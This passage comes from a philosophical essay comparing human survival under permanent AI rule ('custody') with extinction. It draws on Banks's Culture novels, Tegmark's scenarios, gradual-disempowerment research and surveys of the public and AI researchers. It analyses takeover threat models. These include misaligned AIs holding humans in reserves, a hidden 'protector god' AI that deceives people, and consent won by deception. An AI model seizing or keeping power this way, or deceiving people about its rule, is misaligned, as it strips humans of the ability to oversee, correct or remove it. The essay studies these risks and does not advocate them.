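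His comparison of the two drivers suggests different answers for people already alive and for their descendants. Asking an AI to spare people who don't want to die is like driving to hospital, because it would save them from a disaster. Continuing to have children for a billion years under an AI that might turn cruel seems more like speeding for pleasure. Someone who accepted the comparison could want the AI to spare everyone now alive but hope they would be the last generation.

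## Rule by a benevolent AI compared with custody by a misaligned one

In a footnote to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov says he expects any surviving humans to live under superintelligent government. He doesn't argue for this, but it is plausible. People who asked a superintelligence to run their hospitals and defences would soon depend on something far more capable than themselves. If he is right, good futures would differ from bad ones in the terms on which AIs ruled.

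Custody might be bad simply because people lose control, or because they lose it to an AI with the wrong aims. Benevolent stewardship is rule by an AI that aims at the good of humans, whether or not they can remove it. If they can never remove it, they are also in custody, because custody depends on who holds power, not on what the ruler wants. Comparing a benevolent ruler that humans can't remove with a misaligned one lets us vary the ruler's aims while keeping humans equally powerless.

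### The Culture

The favourable picture of life under AI comes from Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels about the Culture, a civilisation of thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run its starships and its Orbitals, enormous artificial rings where most people live. Banks explains in *A few notes on The Culture* that its humans live healthily for 350 to 400 years, can switch off pain and work only as a hobby. Nothing is compulsory, and there are no laws. A murderer is offered treatment, and a machine called a "slap-drone" follows him for the rest of his life to stop him killing again. Anyone can call a referendum, and everyone it affects, human or machine, has one vote.

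People can also leave the Culture, while those in the self-governing reserve cannot leave it. When the Culture's ships and habitats voted on whether to go to war, the minority declared itself neutral, and many of its members never rejoined. Individuals may move to another civilisation if they give up the Culture's technology.

Humans in the Culture still have less power than the referendums suggest. Machines usually carry out the results, and the humans involved act mostly as liaison officers. The ships don't need crews, and Banks describes the status of the people aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". If the Minds stopped honouring votes, it is hard to see how humans could make them. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* argues that the Minds keep power through physical strength and monitoring, and that the Culture has locked in the values of the Minds present at its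 founding. A commentator quoted in *The Culture*, an encyclopedia article, thinks a liberal anarchy could exist only if power were beyond corruption, "which means out of human control".

The Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels, is a pleasant place because Banks made the Minds, the AIs that run it, kind. He thought real AIs might well agree to help the civilisation that made them, especially if designers could shape their software to favour it, but a novel can't be evidence that designers will succeed.

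A benevolent AI would have little reason to confine a billion people to one planet. Banks calculates that the matter in the Earth could make 1,500 Orbitals, each with room for perhaps 50 billion people, though he admits that no material may be strong enough to build them. The Culture's population would fit on fewer than half of them.

But the Culture doesn't want to fill the universe, and Banks thinks any sensible AI would find it boring to spread copies of itself everywhere. Its thirty trillion people are 30,000 times the population of the reserve. If the Culture stayed that size for a billion years, its human lives would score only 3 × 10⁻¹² on the proportional view. A kind AI ruler would therefore recover almost none of the loss that makes custody look nearly as bad as extinction, unless it also wanted far more good lives to exist.

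### The Minds as main characters

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the Culture's main problem is the Minds themselves, even if they never meddle. He compares the Culture to Narnia, where four children seem to be the heroes but the lion Aslan defeats the White Witch, and could have done so without them. Yudkowsky asks whether readers would prefer a world with the same health, wealth, freedom and technology but without any Minds to take over as main characters. Anyone who says yes sees the Minds as a drawback, though perhaps one worth accepting.

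Banks recognises part of the problem when he writes that people hate to feel useless, and that the Culture's citizens need the good works of Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations, to feel useful vicariously. Yudkowsky answers that the Minds could do those works better and faster, and that preventing suffering can't give life lasting meaning because one day there may be nobody left to rescue.

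He would rather have existing people grow more intelligent at a comfortable pace and eventually decide for themselves what sort of galaxy to create. In the meantime, he thinks superintelligences should either stay off the humans' "local playing field" or share it only with people whose emotions let them live happily alongside far more capable minds. He also suggests making the first superintelligence without consciousness if possible, partly so that it doesn't displace humans as the main characters.

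The self-governing reserve does better than the Culture by part of this standard. Its AI stays outside the reserve, so a reformer on Earth could matter more to her society than any human matters to the Culture. But she could never become anything that might rival the AI, whereas some people in the Culture have their personalities transcribed into AIs.

Commenters on the essay doubt that humans could avoid being overshadowed. One points out that if people can grow into Minds, somebody among six billion will want to do it immediately and could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. Another thinks humans need something like the Minds to protect them from anyone who tries to seize power. Humans may therefore be outclassed in any future with this technology, even one they direct, which makes being outclassed a weaker objection to AI rule in particular.

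Yudkowsky also writes that he would not, on his own authority, create a conscious superintelligence that might settle humanity's fate, because that would take other people's destiny away from them. Even if the AI turned out to be kind, they would have had no say in creating it.

### Cases between the Culture and a zoo

The physicist Max Tegmark describes 12 possible futures in his book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) briefly defines them. Under a "gatekeeper", an AI prevents anyone from creating another superintelligence but otherwise interferes as little as it can, and technological progress stalls forever. Under a "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. Tegmark's dictator divides the Earth into sectors that make their own laws, but in every sector it bans weapons, rival superintelligences and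 evading surveillance.

Both cases closely resemble the self-governing reserve. Residents could not tell from the rules alone whether the AI had banned rivals to protect humans or to protect itself. They might find out only if someone discovered a safe way to build a second superintelligence, because a benevolent AI would presumably then relax the ban, while a misaligned one would have no reason to.

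Tegmark's "zookeeper" keeps some humans alive, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. His "protector god" makes people as happy as it can without disturbing their feeling that they control their own destiny, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. This AI is benevolent, but people who don't believe it exists can't agree to its rule or dismiss it. It would presumably also have to let some people die whom it could save, because too many miracles would reveal it. Its use of deception makes it more like the AI that runs the managed population than like the Culture's Minds.

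The table compares the terms of rule, separating benevolent AIs that people chose from those that took power without asking.

| | Benevolent and chosen | Benevolent but imposed | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for humans | Enough to live and grow | Enough to live and grow | Whatever the AI can easily spare |
| Who sets the limits | People at first, then the AI on the terms they agreed | The AI, for people's sake | The AI, for its own purposes |
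| Consent at the start | From people alive at the time | None | None, or consent won by deception |
| Power to revoke | Only if people kept it | None, unless the AI grants it | None |
| The rest of the universe | Something people would endorse | Whatever the AI thinks good | Whatever serves the AI's aims |

"Something people would endorse" could include a civilisation with hardly any humans in it. Nesov counts very different minds as part of humanity's future if the members of that future would, on reflection, recognise them as a good part of it. On his definition, a galaxy full of machines could be either a success or a loss for humanity, depending on whether those members would recognise the machines in this way.

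### Giving power away

People might hand power to AIs without any AI seizing it. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if each AI did what its designers intended. States that no longer depended on their citizens' labour would have little incentive to represent them. These states could also use AI to influence culture and behaviour, making it harder for people to organise against the change. Because human flourishing takes substantial resources, Kulveit and colleagues think permanent disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction or something like it.

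The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, described the process in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours. He expects politicians to rely more and more on AI advisers, and to govern better in the short run as a result. Most people would probably be better off at first too, because nearly everything would get cheaper. They might live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy kept doubling in size, until land or energy became scarce again.

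Duvenaud imagines ten to a hundred people living comfortably on an acre of land. The same sunlight and energy could support millions of simulated minds, perhaps more sympathetic and morally better ones, so keeping the humans might start to look "criminally decadent". By his figures, each person would use resources that could support at least 10,000 simulated minds. The LessWrong commenter conscious bob quotes a similar thought from Banks's novel *Consider Phlebas*, in which an enemy of the Culture predicts that the Minds will one day notice how wasteful and inefficient their humans are.

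An AI that cared equally about every mind might think this way, while one that cared specially about humans wouldn't, so the impartially benevolent AI could be more dangerous to humans. Duvenaud replies that existing humans should get to decide roughly what happens to the future. He would find it very surprising if the best possible world required everyone now alive to die. If people wanted to create better beings, he says, they could do so while their institutions still served them.

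Wiblin objects that some things may be good whatever people think of them, and that the AIs' own preferences might count. Duvenaud believes that what is good depends on our minds, but his proposal doesn't really depend on that belief. People who think moral truths are independent of us also have a reason to keep humans in charge for now, because humans could hand over power later but might never get it back once they gave it up.

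Duvenaud admits that he cannot conclusively rule out humans keeping "some small rent forever". But *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says humans would be unlikely to survive for long after handing over power in this way.

Gradual disempowerment also makes consent hard to interpret. A farmer who sells one field a year to the same neighbour agrees to every sale, but may never have decided to stop being a farmer. Voters and ministers could likewise accept each new use of AI without anyone choosing the result. To consent to benevolent stewardship, people would have to agree to the whole arrangement while they could still refuse it.

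### Whether slight concern would stay slight

Comfortable custody seems to require a misaligned AI that cares about humans enough to keep them but not enough to share much with them. A commenter on Nesov's essay calls this "a very fragile equilibrium". If the AIs valued humans a little less, they would use the resources for something else and people would die out, but if they valued humans a little more, they would share power. It does seem odd for an AI to care whether people live but ignore what they want.

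Nesov thinks the middle case is quite natural. He compares it to humans discovering an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. We probably wouldn't want it to die out or suffer if protecting it were safe and took very little effort, but we would be unlikely to give it half the Earth. He adds that if the AIs could keep their own values from drifting, their slight concern for humans would last indefinitely.

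The two sides may be picturing different kinds of concern. Let the AI's total resources be 1 and humans' share be *x*. If each extra bit of resources for humans matters to the AI as much as the last, its satisfaction could be

*U* = *a* × *x* + (1 − *x*).

The AI gives humans everything if *a* is above 1 and nothing if *a* is below 1, so there is no stable middle. But if its concern diminishes as humans get more, as in the earlier model of a gift from a mildly kind AI, it gives them a limited share *k*, which depends on how much it cares. If people need a billionth of the resources to survive on Earth, the upper end of Greenblatt's estimate, and we count anything up to a tenth as a small share, then any *k* from 10⁻⁹ to 0.1 produces the middle case, in which humans survive on a small share. The largest of these values is a hundred million times the smallest, so the middle case doesn't require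 a precise value of *k*.

An AI that wanted only to prevent human extinction would have diminishing concern, since one secure reserve would remove most of the risk. An AI that wanted as much human happiness as possible might not. An AI that respected people's choices would have to consider their wishes about how the galaxies are used as well as how their schools are run. Nobody knows which kind of concern training would leave behind, if any. Both sides could agree that an AI with some real concern would give people excellent medicine and long lives, but they disagree about whether it would also give them stars or power.

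A misaligned AI could also give humans less than life on Earth. Another commenter repeats Yudkowsky's argument that leaving Earth its sunlight would be like a billionaire giving you a couple of dollars, which billionaires don't do. Nesov replies that there are too many causes for a billionaire to help them all, whereas humanity is a single conspicuous case that an AI could easily spare the resources to help. This is a decent argument that humanity would survive, but it doesn't show that the AI would give people more than survival.

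Nesov also considers a less generous AI that lets humanity disappear while it needs the space, then rebuilds humanity from genetic data and internet archives. He accepts that this would kill everyone now alive. For someone who counts only existing people, this would be equivalent to extinction, however well people lived in the rebuilt civilisation.

### Which losses benevolence and consent repair

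If a ruling AI were benevolent, people wouldn't have to fear that it would neglect or torment them, and it could let them learn, change themselves and settle other worlds. If it also cared about people who might come to exist, it could fill distant galaxies with good lives. On the proportional view, that would restore nearly all the value lost under custody, whether or not anyone had agreed to the AI's rule. A hedonist could be equally satisfied. On both views, losing control is bad only because control protects people from rulers with the wrong aims.

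For people who value freedom in itself, benevolence is not enough, because someone ruled by Pettit's kindly master still has a master. Consent repairs part of this loss. If humanity understood the choice and made it freely, it would have used its power to determine its own future, and no individual or company would have decided for everyone else. But consent can't improve an AI's aims, and people who were tricked or frightened into accepting a misaligned AI would lose as much as they would in a takeover. People also can't consent for those born later, who would have had no more say in the agreement than in a conquest.

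If each generation could dismiss the AI, she would have a say, but then the AI would not hold effectively all power and the arrangement would not be custody. A power to dismiss the AI also protects people who have misjudged it. Suppose they are 70% sure that an AI is benevolent, and that its permanent rule would score 0.8 if it is and practically nothing if it isn't. The expected score is 0.56. Now suppose they can dismiss it and reach 0.5 without it, and that they would dismiss a misaligned AI half the time and a benevolent one, by mistake, a tenth of the time. The expected score rises to

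0.7 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5) + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.61.

If they were more than about 89% sure that the AI was good, permanent rule would be the better choice on the same figures, because they would lose more by dismissing good rulers than they would gain by removing bad ones. They would need remarkable evidence to be that confident in a mind that understood them far better than they understood it.

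Neither an AI's benevolence nor human consent to its rule would by itself give humans back the leading role in history. People who had happily voted to be ruled by the Minds, the AIs of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, would still live among beings that could do everything better. A benevolent AI might eventually change that by helping humans become its equals, but after some nine thousand years of the Culture, most of its people still have little influence over its direction.

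## What the public and experts think about extinction and other catastrophes

Arguments about how bad human survival under AI control would be often rest on intuition. Parfit relied on intuition when he judged that, in a war that killed everyone, the deaths of the last survivors would matter more than all the earlier deaths. People also rely on it when they refuse to risk a happy world for a small chance of a better one. Philosophers who write about extinction may have unusual intuitions, so we should also consider what other people think.

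Researchers do not appear to have published any study in which people directly compare human survival under AI control with extinction. Psychologists have asked people how bad extinction would be compared with other catastrophes, and respondents to several surveys have estimated how likely AI is to cause a disaster. What people think of survival under AI control has to be inferred from these answers.

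### Parfit's question put to the public

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, turned Parfit's thought experiment into a survey. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Parfit's middle case killed 99%, but the researchers used 80% so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

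Each participant saw one of up to five versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants were reminded to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. In a fourth, they were told that if humanity survived, it would live for a very long time in a future better than today "in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression.

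The table gives the share of each sample who found extinction uniquely bad. The samples were 1,251 members of the British public, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | Committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
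| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in a different order, which was about a third of the students who saw the plain question.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims. If deaths are what matter, the gap between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying is four times as large as the gap between 80% and 100% dying. When the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, twice as many British participants found extinction uniquely bad. The increase among Americans was smaller and not quite statistically significant. Most participants still didn't find extinction uniquely bad, which may be because sterility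 still seriously harms living people who want children.

In a separate sample of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future if humanity survived tended to judge extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. The average participant expected that future to be about as good as the present. Many of the people who gave Parfit's "wrong" answer may therefore have agreed with him about values but expected much less from the future.

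To put the answers on a numerical scale, let extinction be 0, no catastrophe 1, and 80% of people dying *B*. The gap between no catastrophe and 80% dying is 1 − *B*, and the gap between 80% and 100% dying is *B*. Anyone who finds the first gap greater puts *B* below 0.5, as 77% of British participants did when asked the plain question. If they meant this literally, they should prefer an even chance of extinction or no catastrophe to the certain death of 80% of humanity. That gamble would lower the expected death toll from 80% to 50%, but many of them would surely hesitate to take it. The three-outcome task doesn't test this.

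### What the answers imply about custody

People who think extinction is bad mainly because of the killing should think that custody without killing is much better. It is harder to tell what the minority who found extinction uniquely bad would think of custody, because extinction ends the human species and prevents whatever it might have become, while custody preserves the species but loses most of that future. Someone who cares about humanity's survival and someone who cares about its cosmic potential would give the same answer to the survey but could disagree completely about custody.

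The version with a very good future doesn't settle this either. An AI could end war, crime and depression in the self-governing reserve or the managed population, and make people there much happier than they are today. A future that is better in every conceivable way would presumably include freedom, but participants may not have thought about who was in charge. The description also doesn't mention other planets. In this version, 77% of British participants found extinction uniquely bad, but that is no evidence that they would mind humanity losing the chance to settle other galaxies. If anything, it suggests they would see great value in a long, happy future on Earth.

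Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed American and Chinese samples for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Between 66% and 70% of each group said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% said it would be good.

Americans also rated possible reasons for thinking extinction good or bad. The strongest reasons for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, a failure in our duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. Custody could avoid much of this, because people in the reserve would keep their libraries and have descendants, and nobody would need to die painfully. So most of these participants would probably prefer custody to extinction by a wide margin. But they were explaining a judgement about extinction, not comparing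 it with custody, and "progress" could mean humanity's ability to achieve more, which custody might end, rather than what it has already achieved.

Neither group of researchers asked about a disaster like custody. Schubert and colleagues set aside existential catastrophes that humans survive, as Schubert had in his EA Global talk, *psychology of existential risk* (2018). Coleman and colleagues recommend that future work compare extinction with other catastrophes.

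Researchers could easily test this directly by asking participants to rank a free future, comfortable survival under an AI's permanent control, and extinction, and then to say which gap is greater. Anyone who chose the gap between AI control and extinction would be valuing custody above 0.5. Researchers could then vary whether the AI shaped people's beliefs and whether free humans would have settled other stars. If the survey didn't mention settling other stars, most participants would probably imagine a free future much like the present, and would rate custody far higher than if they compared it with the best feasible future.

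### Polls about losing control of AI

Pollsters have asked separately how likely extinction and loss of control are, but not how bad each would be. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. It found that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control. So at least 10% thought loss of control was likely but didn't think the destruction of humanity was. The poll doesn't show what they thought would happen instead. Some may have imagined something like custody, and others perhaps an internet full of programs that nobody could switch off.

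An earlier American survey shows that people can hold these beliefs loosely. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2023, 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction and 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 5% agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since people could deliberately use AI they controlled to kill everyone, but some participants probably just tended to agree with whatever they read.

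### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

The best-known figures from experts come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each researcher who reached the relevant part of the survey answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

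| What the question asked about, 2023 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing this | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing this within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |

Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome this bad.

Journalists often describe such figures as the probability of extinction, but the question combines extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who answers 10% might mean a 10% chance that humans die out, a 10% chance that they live on under AI control, or some mix of the two. An average answer of 16.2% is compatible with an average chance of extinction anywhere from zero to 16.2%.

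The word "similarly" is also a problem, because researchers have to decide how bad disempowerment would be before they can say how likely it is. Suppose two researchers agree that there is a 4% chance of extinction and an 8% chance of comfortable custody. One thinks custody would be nearly as bad as extinction and answers 12%. The other thinks it would be far better, leaves it out and answers 4%. Their answers differ only because they disagree about how bad custody would be. The survey results therefore can't be used to determine how bad researchers think custody would be, because each answer already depends on that judgment.

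The three sets of answers don't fit together well either. The question about inability to control AI received a higher figure than the general question about AI advances. It should have received the same figure or a lower one, because losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to such a disaster. People might also deliberately use an AI to cause one. Different researchers answered each question, so no individual was inconsistent. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

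AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next edition, which used answers from December 2024 but wasn't published until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the mean answer to the general question rose to 18.3% and the median doubled to 10%. With the answers to all three versions combined, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% at least a 25% chance.

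The survey still combined extinction with disempowerment, so researchers may have become more worried about extinction, more worried about losing control, or more inclined to count losing control as equally severe. Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited took part. Employees of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues it recruited from.

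Answers to similar questions also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a Harvard event on the subject an adapted version of the general question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had added a qualification about AI development continuing unimpeded, and AI had advanced considerably since 2023.

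Critics think the question exaggerates the danger. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the question's framing and argues that it draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Surveys that let researchers answer in their own words suggest less concern about extinction. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes sorting thousands of these answers by hand and finding that most worries were more immediate and social. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

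This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which she sees every day. Researchers' views on policy also don't show how they compare extinction with survival under AI control. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could want that to prevent extinction, AI control or mass unemployment.

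### A debate among people who think about the long term

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good, held a debate that came closer to the question of human survival under AI control. Readers voted on whether additional effort would be better directed at reducing the chance of extinction than at increasing the value of futures in which "we" survive.

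The forum defined "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth, much as Bostrom defines "humanity", so both human survival under AI control and an AI civilisation without humans would count as survival. Someone could therefore vote for improving futures whether they thought human extinction was much worse than survival under AI control or hardly different from it.

Voters were also judging where extra effort would achieve most. A voter might think extinction was the worst possible outcome but still vote for improving futures because so few people worked on that. The voters had also chosen to join a debate on a site where many readers already knew Bostrom's and MacAskill's arguments, so the results are weak evidence of what other people think. They mainly show that people who have thought a lot about the long-term future still disagree about what to do for it.

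### How much an intuition can prove

Surveys can provide good evidence of what people want, which matters even if people are mistaken about what is valuable, because decisions about AI affect everyone. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that much research on existential risk defines it as the risk of losing enormous amounts of value, using assumptions that most people don't share. They consider this undemocratic in a field that claims to speak for humanity.

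The answers to the plain question support them, since about three-quarters of the British public didn't find extinction uniquely bad. But most participants did find it uniquely bad when they read that the future would be excellent, so part of the disagreement seems to be about what will happen rather than what is valuable. The survey also can't show whether people accept the proportional view, because anyone who thinks a long, happy future on Earth is very valuable could give the same answer.

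It is harder to say whether intuitions are evidence about what is actually better, but it would be difficult to argue about value without them. Both those who reject the proportional view and those who accept it can be relying on intuitions. Someone might reject it because it makes a billion happy lives in every generation almost worthless, which seems wrong, while those who accept it rely on the intuition that a life matters just as much in another galaxy as on Earth. We can't dismiss one of these merely for being an intuition and keep the other.

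People are poor judges of very large numbers, though. In a study from the early 1990s, people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds as to save 200,000. Nobody can feel the difference between the 10¹⁶ lives the reserve might contain and the 10³² that the accessible universe might hold. If the reserve seems to preserve most of what matters, this could be because value has a low ceiling or because we can't imagine the other lives. The feeling would be the same in both cases, so it is weak evidence for a ceiling.

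Coleman and colleagues found that comparing extinction with a smaller catastrophe can help people take its scale into account. They asked Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among participants who had first considered a risk to a city of a million people. The exercise had no measurable effect on how much participants prioritised extinction over healthcare, education and other issues.

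In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its size. The lesson didn't change their priorities either. It lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%, though it gave no obvious reason to think extinction less likely. People's stated priorities therefore don't seem to follow closely from their beliefs about what is at stake.

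People also make mistakes when the goal is clear. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) studied how people divide resources among several threats to humanity's survival. Humanity must escape all of them to survive, so if it faces independent risks of 50% and 10%, its chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. Cutting the larger risk by ten percentage points raises this to 54%, while removing the smaller one entirely raises it only to 50%. People may still find it more satisfying to remove a danger completely. Such mistakes are a reason to distrust people's snap judgements about policy, but a weaker reason to distrust their judgements of value, where there is no agreed answer to check against.

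The effects of wording also need careful interpretation. In one sample, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's "very highest priority", but another sample ranked it sixth out of eight issues on average, so at least one of the questions is a poor guide to what people think. The reminder about long-term consequences is different, because it gave participants a relevant fact they may have overlooked. An answer that changes for that reason could be better than the original, though a bold instruction to consider the future also hints at the answer the researchers expect.

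Schubert and colleagues accept that the answers to their plain question may not be people's considered views. Participants who were better at resisting tempting but wrong answers to puzzles were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that reflection might move people towards Parfit's view, but it doesn't prove the view is correct. People who do well on such puzzles may also differ from others in politics, education and other ways. The people committed to reducing existential risk had presumably reflected more than anyone else in the study, but they may have joined the cause because they already agreed with Parfit.

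A considered judgement about AI custody would not change if someone called it a zoo instead of a reserve, and it would be based on the case as described. Most of Coleman and colleagues' participants imagined extinction as a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, although some were asked only about a future in which no human ever lives again. People asked about life under an AI would probably imagine cruelty similarly, even if the description said that everyone was comfortable.

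People judge lives much more reliably when they can picture them. Most of us have some idea of what it would be like to raise children and see friends under a government we couldn't remove, and we can compare that with everyone dying. If people consistently preferred such a life after careful thought, that would be fairly strong evidence that custody is better than extinction for the people who live in it. Their feelings about galaxies they will never see would be much weaker evidence of how far custody falls short of the best feasible future.
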